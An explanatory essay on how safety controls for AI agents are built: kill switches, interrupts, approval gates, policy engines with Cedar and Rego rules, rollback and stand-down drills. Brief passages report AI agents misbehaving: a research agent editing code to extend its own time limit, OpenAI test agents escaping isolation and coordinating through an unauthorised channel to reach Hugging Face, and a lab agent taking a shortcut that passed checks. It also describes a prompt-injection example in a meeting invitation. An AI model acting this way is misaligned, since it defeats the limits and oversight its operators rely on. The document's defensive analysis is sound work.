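# Unstandardised safety controls for AI agents and the problem of turning risk levels into requirements

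## What agent controls are, and what it means to standardise them

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools that act on other systems. Besides producing text as a chatbot does, an agent may change a customer's record, send an email or move money. Controls are the technical and human measures that limit, check or halt what an agent does. An interrupt lets a person or a program pause, redirect or end the agent's run. A policy engine sits outside the model and compares each proposed action with written rules. A circuit breaker halts the agent automatically when a measured quantity, such as the day's spending, crosses a threshold. Companies build these controls differently, and the same name often refers to quite different mechanisms.

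Vendors use "kill switch", a common name for the strongest kind of stop, for controls that do different things. The one in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, a package for running agents in production, terminates the agent immediately and rolls back the steps under way. In *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, a manual from the Salesforce company MuleSoft, an operator blocks the agent's identity at its model proxies (relays between the agent and the language model it depends on) and can lift the block later. The procedure does not end the agent's process. In its marketing, MuleSoft also offers a narrower stop that cuts off a single request. Okta, an identity-management firm, uses the name for a manual routine in which administrators disable the agent's record, the linked application and the server that authorises its access. The agent can then obtain no new access tokens, but those it already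 holds work until they expire or somebody revokes them. Okta's product announcement, however, uses "kill switch" for a function that revokes all access tokens instantly.

A customer who uses a kill switch may be left with a stopped process, a running process that cannot reach its model, or a running process that still has working credentials. The vendors share no definition of the term, so it is hard to say that any of them misuses it. Powerful AI systems also run across many computers and cannot be shut down at a single point, so companies are experimenting with layers of defence, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

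### One turn of an agent's loop

A hypothetical refund agent at an online shop reads customers' tickets, issues refunds through an outside payment service and emails the customers. An AI company hosts the language model. The shop runs the harness, the software around the model that runs its loop, holds its credentials and carries out its tool calls. A tool gateway relays the calls between the harness and the outside services. In *Externalization in LLM Agents*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) regard a practical agent as a model operating inside a harness. The distinction matters for control because the model only proposes tool calls, and the harness carries them out.

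A customer submits a ticket saying that a €60 kettle arrived broken. The harness gives the model the ticket and its goal, which is to settle refund tickets under the shop's returns policy. The model plans to look up the order, refund it and write to the customer. If the order checks out, the model proposes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names the refund tool, the order number and the sum. No money has moved yet. The harness reads the proposal, attaches the shop's credential and sends the request through the gateway to the payment service. This step is execution, and from this point an error can cost money. The payment service returns a confirmation, the harness adds it to the text the model receives next, and the loop begins again with the email.

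*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same idea as a formula, in which an agent that operates ordinary software is π(aₜ | hₜ, oₜ, g, c). At step *t* the agent has an internal state *hₜ*, receives an observation *oₜ* (such as the ticket or the payment service's reply) and outputs an action *aₜ*, given the goal *g* and a set of constraints *c*. π is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which engineers call a policy, in a sense unrelated to policy engines. The constraints are one more input to that choice, and nothing in the formula prevents an action that breaks them. Chen and colleagues also distinguish the action a model selects from the permission the system finally exercises. Controls outside the model operate between the two. For example, the refund agent may propose a refund of €60 while the credential in the harness would allow refunds of up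 to €10,000 each.

The shop can put a control at several points on this path, and the position determines what the control can catch. The model is the point closest to the choice. The AI company can train it to refuse certain actions, and the shop can write into its standing instructions that refunds above €100 need a manager. Microsoft considers such instructions useful but unenforceable, because the model receives them in the same stream of text as user input, retrieved documents and possibly text from an attacker. For example, the model would receive a ticket claiming that the manager has already approved everything in the same stream as the refund rule.

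The shop can block a call in the harness, whatever the model proposes. It can add an approval gate, which holds a given action until someone approves it, or have the harness consult a policy engine. Zhou and colleagues report that production harnesses also cap the number of steps, the depth to which agents may start other agents, the cost per step and the running time. These controls apply only to actions that pass through that harness. If the shop later buys a second agent built on other software, its engineers must write them again.

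The tool gateway stands further out, and several agents may share it. MintMCP, which sells such a gateway, has a kill switch of its own: one toggle rejects every tool call that the organisation routes through the gateway, and sessions already open fail on their next request. For the shop this would halt the refund agent along with any other agent on the same gateway, while a call that takes another route would go through. (MuleSoft's switch occupies the mirror position, on the path between the harness and the model.)

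The shop can also apply controls below all of these, at the host and the network. It can run the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment with restricted files and connections, and it can withdraw the credentials that the payment service requires. These controls work even if the harness has a fault, but they are imprecise. A firewall that allows traffic to the payment service cannot distinguish a €60 refund from a €6,000 one. Shutting down the host may also stop healthy agents running on it. MuleSoft, which sells an alternative, claims that shutting down the host is the only option on most platforms.

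People approve actions before an agent takes them and supervise the agent while it runs. Supervision can be slow. Axios reports that at OpenAI, an AI monitor alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous, and responders must then pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. A refund agent could settle many tickets in that time. A human decision also needs an enforcement point, the place in the system where a decision to allow or block an action takes effect. When a manager clicks "reject", the click has no effect unless software then blocks the call.

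### What there is to standardise

A call to standardise agent controls can mean agreeing on vocabulary, interfaces, required performance or test methods. Some of these agreements would have much larger effects than others.

A common vocabulary would have spared Okta's customers some confusion. It would also help within single companies. Microsoft, for example, has to warn administrators that the actions in its Foundry control plane, where developers manage agents, differ from the "Block" and "Unblock" actions in its Microsoft 365 admin centre. But defining a switch does not make it work faster or require anyone to have one.

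An interface is an agreed form in which components exchange information. Microsoft has proposed one for policy checks, the Agent Control Specification, whose published example carries a beta version number. It defines eight points in an agent's run, from startup to shutdown, at which the harness can request a decision. It also defines the format of the request and the possible decisions (allow, warn, deny or escalate). In Microsoft's example, a rule forbids an agent from emailing outside recipients. Programs written in two programming languages load this rule and return the same decision on the same message. Automated tests check that further versions of the software also return matching decisions.

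That uniformity is real but limited. Each customer still writes its own rules, and the facts about the session come from a snapshot that the harness supplies. If the shop's harness leaves out the three refunds that a shopper has already had this week, the policy engine will return a standard verdict based on the wrong facts.

Required performance is what the control must achieve. Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor Execution Control*, a specification for software that confines agents to graded levels of privilege, limits an agent at the lowest level to five requests a second, with a burst allowance of ten. If the agent sends eleven in rapid succession, ten must succeed and the eleventh must produce an error. Two assessors who tried this on the same product would reach the same verdict. The requirements for stopping an agent are much less detailed. Only one of the fourteen conditions in the conformance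 list mentions the kill switch, and it requires the software to record the result even if the routine that should end the agent fails. The list sets no time limit for the stop and no condition on actions already under way.

Test methods settle how anyone would check. The same specification obliges testers to cover the kill switch's "operation and failure modes", which names a topic without laying down a procedure. The omission matters more than it may seem. A vendor who promises a stop within two seconds could count from the operator's click or from the moment the command reaches the harness, and could run the test on an idle agent or on one in the middle of a payment. For the refund agent, the four objects of standardisation might look like this (the figures are invented):

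| Object | What the parties agree on | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | "Stop" means an interrupt that ends the run | Whether the product has one, and how well it works |
| Interface | Every harness accepts the same stop command and returns the same status report | What the harness does on receiving the command |
| Required performance | No new refund request reaches the payment service more than two seconds after the command | How the vendor achieves this, and how anyone measures it |
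| Test method | An assessor sends the command during 200 trial runs, half of them in mid-payment, and counts the requests that arrive at a dummy payment service | The vendor's internal design |

### Frameworks, guidance, standards and laws

Agreements of this kind can appear in documents of very different standing. A framework is a structured guide to identifying and treating risks that leaves the choice and design of controls to its user. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues' (2026) report on agentic risk is close to a framework. It is a companion to the Singapore Consensus, which sets out research priorities for AI safety and had contributors from 13 countries. One of the report's ten principles is interruptibility, which it defines as the ability of human operators to "safely pause, redirect, stop, and reverse" an agent's actions at any point, by means that the agent cannot tamper with.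 The shop's engineers could use these principles to identify what to worry about, but not to determine whether the product they are assessing passes.

Guidance is more specific about who should do what. Under the same principle, Bengio and colleagues advise agent developers to build shutdown mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, and advise deployers (here, the shop) to set thresholds for intervention according to their own tolerance for risk. The advice is voluntary, and two competent shops could follow it and set different thresholds.

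A technical standard, in the strict sense, is a published specification precise enough for two assessors to test a product and reach the same verdict. In the report's example from the neighbouring field of agent identity, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its outgoing web requests under a published standard, HTTP Message Signatures, so any website can run a pass-or-fail check that a request came from the agent. The report presents interruptibility as resting on principles and separate company designs, with no equivalent check. Bengio and colleagues find that developers have more interoperable tools where a principle comes from established security engineering.

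Unlike all of these, laws are binding. The EU's AI Act, in the passage of Article 14 that the report quotes, requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button". The passage sets no time limit and doesn't specify what must have stopped once someone presses the button. Microsoft's rate limit is exact to the single request, but it binds only those who adopt it. Whether a rule is binding therefore doesn't depend on how precise it is. Legislators who want both usually have to combine a law with a technical standard, and connect the two with a conformity assessment (the procedure that shows whether a product meets a requirement). A document's title doesn't reliably show whether it is binding. China's *AI Safety and Governance Framework 2.0* is titled a framework, yet Bengio and colleagues describe it as mandating "circuit breakers" and "one-click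 control" for highly autonomous operations.

### From a risk level to a requirement

Many governance schemes sort agents into risk tiers, such as low, medium and high, and attach requirements to each tier. Someone assigns an agent to a tier by the harm it could do, and the scheme's requirements for that tier then apply. Suppose the refund agent is assigned to the high tier because it spends the shop's money without asking, and that tier requires "a stop mechanism". Someone must still turn those words into an actual product, a step the scheme takes for granted.

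Suppose the agent misreads a ticket and sends a refund of €6,000 instead of €60, with more such refunds queued, and an operator presses the stop button a second later. With a switch of Microsoft's type, the agent terminates and the software tries to reverse the step in progress, which will work if the payment service allows reversals. With MuleSoft's, the agent's next request to its model fails, but the €6,000 is already on its way, and any calls the harness has queued may follow. Under Okta's manual routine, the harness can keep issuing refunds until its token expires or an administrator revokes it. All three shops could truthfully say that their high-risk agent has a stop mechanism.

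A requirement must identify a single result that someone can check, but it can leave the design to the vendor. The two-second rule in the table would let one vendor end the process and another revoke the token, and an assessor could hold both to it. Without a checkable result, a higher tier may not even protect better than a lower one. A medium-tier shop whose only duty is to require approval for refunds above €100 would have caught the €6,000 error before any money moved, while a high-tier shop with the required stop mechanism might have lost the money.

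## Interrupts: approval pauses, stops and shutdowns

An interrupt is a sequence of events, and products differ at almost every step. Something triggers the interrupt, the run halts at a certain point, and the harness saves or discards its state. Requests that have already left the harness and any sub-agents (helper agents that the first agent started) carry on unless something downstream blocks them. An approval pause also needs a way to resume the run, while a shutdown ends the run and may leave nothing to resume from.

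### From trigger to halt

A person can trigger an interrupt at will, for example when an operator at the online shop sees the refund agent paying out on suspicious tickets. A program can trigger one under a fixed rule, such as holding every refund above €100 until a manager approves it. Zhou and colleagues also describe escalation triggers, which let an agent run freely until a risk signal appears, such as an irreversible operation or a confidence score below a threshold. The model can also pause the run by asking the user a question, but this is weak protection against the model's own errors, because misreading €60 as €6,000 would not itself prompt a question.

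An approval gate pauses the run just before a tool call, when the harness has the complete proposed call but has not sent it. A stop command can also arrive while the model is generating text, while a request is travelling to the payment service, or while the harness waits for the reply. If the harness checks for stop commands only between steps, it will finish the current step before stopping. Zhou and colleagues also list post-execution review, in which the agent acts and a person inspects the result before the agent commits it or continues. This suits a code change that nobody has merged yet but is a poor fit for a refund, because the money has already been sent by the time anyone reviews it.

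A pause has to preserve enough information for the run to continue. LangChain's *Interrupts*, a documentation page for the agent-building toolkit LangGraph, describes a pause that saves the state of the run and waits indefinitely for outside input. On Monday, a manager can therefore approve a refund that the agent proposed on Friday, even though a colleague may have refunded the same order by phone on Saturday. Chen and colleagues warn that even a short delay can cause a "time-of-check/time-of-use failure", in which the software changes after an agent inspects it but before the agent acts. A careful developer would have the harness look up the order again between the approval and the payment.

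### What the person can decide

The system card for OpenAI's Operator, a 2025 agent that used a web browser on the user's behalf, describes three controls. Operator asked users to confirm actions with real-world consequences. On sensitive sites such as email, it required them to supervise actively, which OpenAI called "watch mode". It declined some high-risk tasks even if the user approved them.

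Bedrock Agents, Amazon's cloud service for building agents, offers two kinds of human check. Under "user confirmation", a person approves a proposed action as it stands. Under "return of control", the person can change the action's parameters or add context before it goes ahead. LangChain has a component that lets a reviewer approve, edit or reject individual tool calls, under a policy the developer configures. With the power to edit, a manager at the shop could correct a proposed refund of €6,000 to €60, rather than reject it and rely on the agent to get the next attempt right.

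Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can stop it mid-task or redirect it without abandoning the job. Stopping is the stronger control because the harness can enforce it, whereas a new instruction works only if the model follows it.

The term "human approval" is therefore as vague as "stop mechanism". It could mean a yes-or-no click, a chance to correct the figures, or continuous supervision.

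### Resuming can repeat earlier steps

In LangChain's toolkit, developers divide an agent's work into blocks of code called nodes. A paused run resumes at the beginning of the node that contains the pause, not at the line where it paused. LangChain tells its users that any code in the node before the interrupt will run again.

Suppose one node of the refund agent looks up the order, emails the customer that a refund is on its way, and then waits for the manager's approval. When the manager approves, the harness repeats the lookup and the email. The second lookup is harmless, but the customer gets a duplicate email. If the same node had a second approval pause, the steps before the first pause would run three times. If the developer had put a payment before the pause, the shop could pay twice.

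Other toolkits also restart the interrupted code, but with differences that a developer could easily miss. Strands Agents reruns the code that requested the pause and only then gives it the person's answer. CloudWeGo's *Eino* reruns the node, but under the manual's procedure for versions before 0.7.0, it replaces the node's original input with an empty value unless the developer has saved it beforehand. A refund node that would simply repeat its work in LangChain's toolkit might therefore have no order number or amount to work with in Eino.

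Developers can work around the problem. In a LangChain forum thread, *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, one team describes work that must run exactly once before a human checks it. To guarantee that, the team would have to split each such node in two and put the pause at the start of the second. The team had also found an internal flag that marks a resumed run, but some automatic retries switch it on too, so they thought it unsuitable for a finished product. Developers usually protect payments with an idempotency key, a unique label on each request that lets the payment service recognise a duplicate and execute the request only once. The harness has to save the key before the pause and reuse it afterwards, because if the node generates a new key each time it runs, the payment service will treat the duplicate as a new refund.

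The same danger arises when an outage, rather than a person, interrupts the work. Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?* warns that an agent that blindly retries an unfinished purchase once the connection returns may buy twice. The article recommends that agents prepare work after an outage but leave high-impact actions until a person has verified what went through. Its model is the city council of Hamilton, New Zealand, which kept its online services closed after Microsoft began restoring its own, then reopened them one by one after checks.

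### Graduated containment

Stopping an agent completely has drawbacks, and an operator who fears them may hesitate. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025), a governance framework by three IBM employees, therefore proposes a "containment ladder". The lowest rung slows individual tool calls, higher rungs pause the agent or isolate it from sensitive resources, and the top rung is a kill switch from which the agent cannot recover. The severity of the anomaly determines which rung is used. The framework also has restricted modes, such as read-only operation, in which the refund agent could keep reading tickets while the harness blocked payments.

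Khan and colleagues want operators to commit to a maximum time to halt, a probability that the halt succeeds, and conditions for recovery. In their example, the system must halt a medical agent's unauthorised access to patient records within 200 milliseconds, with at least 99.9% reliability. These figures are illustrative, and the paper includes a plan for validating the framework but no test results. To claim 99.9% reliability with 95% confidence, an assessor would need about 3,000 successes in a row, assuming independent trials (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Khan and colleagues plan a bank of 50 to 100 test scenarios, but 100 successes in a row would still be compatible with a failure rate of almost 3% at that confidence level.

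Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report by authors from companies, universities and civil society, divides the responses differently. When a monitor detects a failure, the system can stop, escalate to a human, or retry with a revised plan. The robustness of the monitoring should depend on the stakes of the agent's actions, whether they are reversible, and what the agent's design enables it to do. The report classes financial transactions and sent communications, the refund agent's two main activities, as irreversible. Retrying a refund could pay the customer twice unless the harness first checks whether the original payment went through.

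Khan and colleagues grade responses by how much power the agent loses, while Partnership on AI distinguishes them by what happens next. Two vendors could therefore both advertise a "graduated response" when the only step they share is stopping the agent completely.

### Keeping the stop out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit a limit may remove it in the course of an ordinary task. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, describes an example from the company Sakana AI, which in 2024 introduced an agent to automate scientific research. Its testers limited how long each experiment could run. When experiments exceeded the limit, the agent tried to edit the code to extend it, rather than make the experiments faster as it should have. An agent could do this without any wish to escape control, because the limit was blocking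 its goal and was in code that it could change.

This is why guidance calls for a stop that the agent cannot tamper with. Huawei's security policy for agents on its HarmonyOS operating system forbids them to disable the "back" key or the functions that end a process. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* likewise says an agent must not be able to halt or tamper with a user's attempt to shut it down. For the shop, this would mean running the stop on a separate service that the refund agent cannot access with its credentials.

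Separation protects the stop command, but stopping an agent's own processes may not be enough, according to advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in Gulf News' *AI's kill switch*. Operators may also need to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the infrastructure that runs their models.

### Three refunds in flight

Suppose the shop's operator presses stop while three refunds are in progress. The payment service has paid the first, but the harness has not received the confirmation. The service has accepted the second and will pay it within a minute. The third is waiting in the tool gateway's queue. Two sub-agents are also running, each in its own process and with its own access token. One emails customers, and the other works through further tickets and can issue refunds itself.

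| What the stop does | What it prevents | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| Closes the approval gate | New refunds that need approval | All three refunds go ahead, as they have passed the gate. Sub-agents continue wherever their calls bypass it |
| Pauses the main agent and saves its state | The main agent's next step | All three refunds go ahead, and both sub-agents continue. Resuming may send a refund again |
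| Redirects the main agent ("no more refunds") | New refunds, if the model complies | All three refunds go ahead. The sub-agents continue unless somebody passes the instruction on |
| Ends the harness process | Everything the main agent would have done next | All three refunds go ahead, with no harness to record the confirmations. Both sub-agents continue |
| Revokes the main agent's token | The third refund, if the payment service checks the token on arrival | The first two refunds stand. Both sub-agents continue on their own tokens |
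| Closes the gateway and empties its queue | The third refund and all sub-agent calls routed through the gateway | The first two refunds stand. Calls by other routes continue |

None of these recovers the first refund. Ending the harness process also leaves the shop with the poorest record of what happened. The operator would have to check with the payment service which refunds are complete, which are pending and which can still be cancelled. To stop the sub-agents, the shop needs a list of everything the main agent has started and a way to end each process and revoke each token.

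Several organisations also want agents to have an undo function. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 1.5* calls for mandatory rollback when a monitor detects anomalous behaviour. Google Cloud has proposed "agent undo stacks", which group an agent's actions so that an operator can reverse each group as a unit. Rollback works well where the environment keeps an earlier version. For example, some programming agents run in a sandbox with a snapshot of the files, and Zhou and colleagues say that sandboxes make rollback feasible.

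Outside such an environment, "rollback" often means a second action that tries to compensate for the first. To recover a mistaken refund, the shop may have to charge the customer again, and the charge can fail. The shop cannot unsend an email, only send a correction. A careless rollback can make matters worse. If the software restores the shop's database to its state before the refund, the database will show no refund although the customer has the money, and the agent may issue the refund again when it resumes.

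### Stand-down drills

A shop can look for these gaps before an emergency. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", which checks that an agent told to stop can no longer access systems and is no longer doing anything. Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, describes how a network operator could run one. An authorised employee gives a test agent several harmless simulated changes, including a queued account update and a pending message to a supplier, and withdraws permission halfway through. Someone then checks independently, rather than trusting a green light on a dashboard, that the queued actions stopped, the credentials stopped working, the delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded all of this. The refund shop could run the same drill against a dummy payment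 service and compare that service's records with the agent's log.

Homeland Security Newswire says the drill must include agents working together, and cites a July 2026 incident. During internal security tests, OpenAI's agents got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation organisation METR found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI describes the agents as research systems with reduced safeguards, so the incident is a poor guide to how a refund agent would behave. But it shows that testing agents one at a time can miss a channel between them.

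### How people use approvals and stops

All these designs assume that a person will notice trouble and respond well. The largest body of evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyses usage records from Claude Code and Anthropic's developer API. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises above 40% by the time they reach 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt more often, in roughly 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) compared with about 5% for new users, according to Blockchain News. Turns at the 99.9th percentile of length grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January.

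The figures suggest that people move from checking each action to watching the run and stepping in when something looks wrong, but other explanations are possible. According to the text of the study republished by The Greek Courier, part of the shift may reflect users configuring Claude Code to their preferences, since it required manual approval by default at the time. People who reach 750 sessions are also a selected group, because those who disliked the agent will have left earlier. If experienced users allow longer turns, each turn contains more to interrupt, so the rate per turn could rise even if users are no more vigilant. The interruption rate also doesn't show whether users interrupted in time.

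The opposite worry is approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as users clicking "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. In responses to a consultation by NIST, the US standards institute, Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity identified it as a core vulnerability. Microsoft argued in its response for sending only higher-impact or uncertain actions to human reviewers. Google DeepMind researchers, in *AI Agent Traps*, anticipate attackers who induce this fatigue or show the reviewer a harmless-looking summary.

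The number most often quoted in support is the approval rate. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* gives it as 93% for Claude Code, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* has a newer figure of 97%. Neither figure proves that users are careless. Let *p* be the share of proposals that a careful reviewer would reject, *d* the share of those that users do reject, and *f* the share of sound proposals that they reject by mistake. The overall rejection rate is then

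*r* = *pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

If users reject 3% of proposals (*r* = 3%) and never reject a sound one (*f* = 0), they could be catching every bad proposal or only one in ten, depending on whether 3% or 30% of proposals are bad. The approval rate is 97% in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers would have to plant proposals they know to be bad and count how many of them users approve. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

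Anthropic has nevertheless acted on its reading of the data by making "auto mode", in which Claude works for longer without asking, the default on several subscription plans. It reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. The company chose those measures and has a commercial interest in the result. It advertises that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes.

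Passi and Singh argue that a person with a working pause button may still fail to intervene in time, because timely intervention also depends on knowing the system's limits, observing enough of what it is doing, and having real control over it. They think builders concentrate on intervention because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of the agent's work. OpenAI told users of ChatGPT's agent mode that "you're always in control", since the agent asks permission before consequential actions and they can stop it at any point. Passi and Singh reply that a pause button doesn't help a user who can't tell when to press it.

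Their best evidence is a case from their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Researchers there asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group, when it should have computed an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. By chance that fly was close to the group average, so the result passed the automatic check, and a reviewer who saw only the final figures would have approved it too. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked.

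Such a review takes time. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five agents exchanged 90 messages, 7,230 words in all, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Reading them at 240 words a minute would take half an hour. The laboratory case shows how an approval can go wrong, but not how often this happens. The researchers also examined the agents after they had finished running, so the case is only indirect evidence about stopping an agent mid-run.

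### The case for approval gates

Asking people to approve a few actions is consistent with the evidence on fatigue, which counts against asking them to approve everything. Approval is especially valuable when nobody can undo the result. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports that the ASD, Australia's cyber security agency, recommends human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions. Microsoft took a similar position in the NIST consultation, even though it was arguing for fewer prompts.

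Suppose, with invented figures, that the refund agent settles 600 tickets a day and a proper check takes 30 seconds. Checking every refund would take the manager five hours a day, and the manager would soon start approving refunds without checking them properly. If only 30 of the refunds exceed €100, requiring approval above that amount would take 15 minutes a day. The manager would also have a fair chance of catching the €6,000 error, provided the screen shows the price of the kettle beside the proposed refund. The other 570 refunds would go out unchecked, and a fraudster who learns of the threshold could submit many claims for €99. An approval gate that handles each refund separately will not catch that pattern, so the shop also needs a control that tracks the running total.

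## Policy engines: rules that allow or block an agent's actions

A policy engine can check the 570 smaller refunds that the manager never sees, because it works without a person. The cloud company AWS offers one in AgentCore, its platform for running agents. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), the engine sits outside the agent's code, at the tool gateway, so a security team can change the rules without modifying the agent. How well an engine like this protects the shop depends on what information it receives and whether any single tool call reveals the harm.

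### One decision, step by step

Suppose the refund agent proposes to refund €180 for a broken coffee machine. The enforcement point holds the call and sends the engine a description of it. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, list what a full description would contain. For this refund it might look as follows:

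| Part of the description | In this case |
|---|---|
| Who acts, and for whom | The refund agent, for the shop's manager |
| Operation and target | Issue a refund through the payment service |
| Arguments | The order number, the customer and €180 |
| Scope of the task | Settle refund tickets under the returns policy |
| Time and history | Two refunds to this customer earlier today |
| Origin of the request | A ticket by a customer, which could contain anything |

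Real engines often receive less information. AgentCore's rules are written in Cedar, a policy language that AWS developed, and can refer only to the caller's identity, the tool, the gateway and the tool's input parameters. If the refund tool takes only an order number and an amount, no Cedar rule can compare the amount with the price of the goods, so a €200 cap would allow a €199 refund for a €60 kettle.

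The engine finds the rules that match the caller, the tool and the target, evaluates their conditions and returns a decision. Cedar returns only allow or deny. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification can also return a warning or escalate to a person, which leads to a pause for approval. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a mathematical study of such gates, includes the option of substituting a different action. For example, an engine could reduce a €250 refund to €200, but the agent might still email the customer about €250 unless the harness reports the change to the agent.

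The enforcement point then allows or blocks the call, and its location affects what the engine can decide. Surapani and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a user asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a line telling it to email the user's salary details to an outside address. If the model obeys, a check at the email gateway receives a valid credential and an outside address, so it must either block all outside email or let this message through. A check in the harness can block this message specifically if it has a record of where each piece of text came from, because the instruction to send it came from the invitation, not the user. But a helper agent that calls the email service directly would bypass the harness. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks at several points, since no single point has both the full context and control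 of the final step.

### The same rule in Cedar and Rego

The shop wants to let the agent issue refunds of up to €200. In Cedar, the rule could read:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"refund-agent",
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource == Service::"payments"
)
when { context.input.amount <= 200 };
```

Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, a widely used general-purpose engine. The same rule could read:

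```
package refunds

default allow := false

allow if {
  input.agent == "refund-agent"
  input.action == "issue_refund"
  input.service == "payments"
  input.amount <= 200
}
```

Both rules allow the €180 refund and block one of €6,000. Cedar has fixed fields for who acts (the principal), the action and the target. Rego treats the request as a document whose fields the shop can name freely, which is more flexible but makes mistakes easier. If the harness calls the field "sum" instead of "amount", the Rego condition is never met and the rule blocks every refund. If the shop had instead allowed everything except refunds above €200, the same mistake would let every refund through.

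Even a correct program can fail to match the requirement. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in which refunds must be limited to "$500 or less", but the rule allows only amounts below $500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500. The error is harmless here, but it shows that two vendors can start from the same sentence and enforce different limits.

### Choices that change the outcome

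Engines differ in what they do when no rule matches. Cedar denies the call. In Rego, the policy's author sets the default in a line beginning "default". If that line is missing, the engine returns no value, and the enforcement point's code determines whether the call goes ahead. Suppose the shop adds a tool for issuing store credit and forgets to write a rule for it. If the default is to deny, the agent can't use the tool and somebody soon complains, but if it is to allow, the agent can issue unlimited credit and the shop may not notice for weeks.

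Rules can also contradict each other. The shop might allow refunds up to €200 and forbid refunds to accounts under investigation for fraud. In Cedar, a prohibition always overrides a permission, whatever the order of the rules. Rego has no such built-in precedence, so each shop has to write its own into the rules, and two shops may do so differently.

Policy engines also differ in whether they take an agent's earlier actions into account. Cedar always returns the same decision for the same request, whatever the agent did before. This makes its decisions easy to audit, but a Cedar rule can't count how many times an agent has done something. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes an extension called Dogwood, whose rules can refer to the agent's earlier actions.

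Finally, the engine may be unavailable. An enforcement point that "fails closed" blocks every call until the engine returns, so customers wait for their money. If it "fails open" instead, calls go through unchecked and the cap no longer applies, so an attacker who can overload the engine can remove the cap. AgentCore fails closed in at least one related case: if an engine has Dogwood rules, requests without a session identifier fail. For a missing permission on the gateway, AWS warns only that "temporal policy enforcement fails" and does not say whether the agent's calls stop or go ahead.

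An engine can also run without blocking anything. AgentCore has a log-only mode for testing rules, in which the engine records its decisions without enforcing them. An assessor therefore has to check that enforcement is switched on, even when the right rules are in the right engine.

### Fixed rules or a second model as judge

A company can write its policy in ordinary prose and have a second language model judge each action against it, instead of writing exact rules. The main advantage is that the model can cover policies that are hard to express as exact rules. Ray gives the example of an assistant that must never email personal information to an unapproved recipient. A program can check the recipient against a list, but deciding whether the message contains personal information requires understanding what it means. Simple text patterns will catch a card number but miss a sentence about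 a customer's illness.

If the shop sets a stricter threshold, the judge misses fewer violations but blocks more legitimate actions. Ray applies a classical statistical result to show that, for any given miss rate, the information available to the judge sets a minimum rate of false alarms. Combining judges that read the same information can't lower this minimum, but giving them better information may.

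Two further results give less reason to trust a judge's test scores. A threshold tuned on ordinary traffic may not hold when an attacker can alter what the judge reads, and the shop's judge would read tickets written by customers. Persuasive wording in a ticket does not affect a rule that adds up euros. Blocking an action can also change what the agent tries next, so a judge's accuracy on recorded runs may not predict how often violations get through in live use.

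Fixed rules are more repeatable, but a wrong rule gives the same wrong answer every time. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which implements one policy as both logical rules and a model judge, makes this point about its own rules. Its checks don't establish that the rules cover every tool or workflow. The paper found the judge's results encouraging, but the judge had received neatly prepared facts and explicit guidance, not raw code. The judge also uses paid model output for every decision, while the rules cost almost nothing to run once written. AWS says in *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* that developers report typical decision times below a millisecond.

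*Jev-Guard* (2026) compares two guards on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking, travel and messaging tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data. One guard routes each action through an editable tree of policies, and the other is a separate model that judges whether to permit the action. Both guards also had explicit rules about the scope of the task, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of rules from the effect of a model's judgement.

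| | Policy tree | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks completed, out of 64 | 51 | 57 |
| Proposed actions blocked in ordinary tasks | 25 | 3 |
| Mean review time per ordinary task | 1.33 seconds | 4.80 seconds |
| Policy violations found in 48 attack tasks | 0 | 0 |

The policy tree was faster, but the judge interfered less. The experiment can't show which is safer. The checker found no violations with either guard in 48 tasks, but if the tasks were independent, the true rate for either guard could still be as high as about 6% at 95% confidence. The checker also didn't cover another 16 attack tasks.

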